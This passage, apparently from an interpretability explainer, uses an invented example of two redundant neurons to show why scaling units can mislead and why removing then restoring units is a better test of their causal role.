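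Scaling units down gradually or amplifying them can mislead when the units are redundant. If we multiply A and B in the invented example by the same factor, the target stays at 7 until the factor falls below 0.5, then drops to 4 at 0.25 and 1 at zero. Amplifying them has no effect because their sum is already above the cap. A researcher who expected a linear response would wrongly conclude that the two neurons don't matter. Removing both and then restoring one is a better test, since restoring A alone raises the target from 1 to 7.

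If a set of units passes all five controls, it is reasonable to say that the network uses them for this behaviour on inputs like those tested. Other units may still be able to produce the same behaviour, as the editing experiments found.
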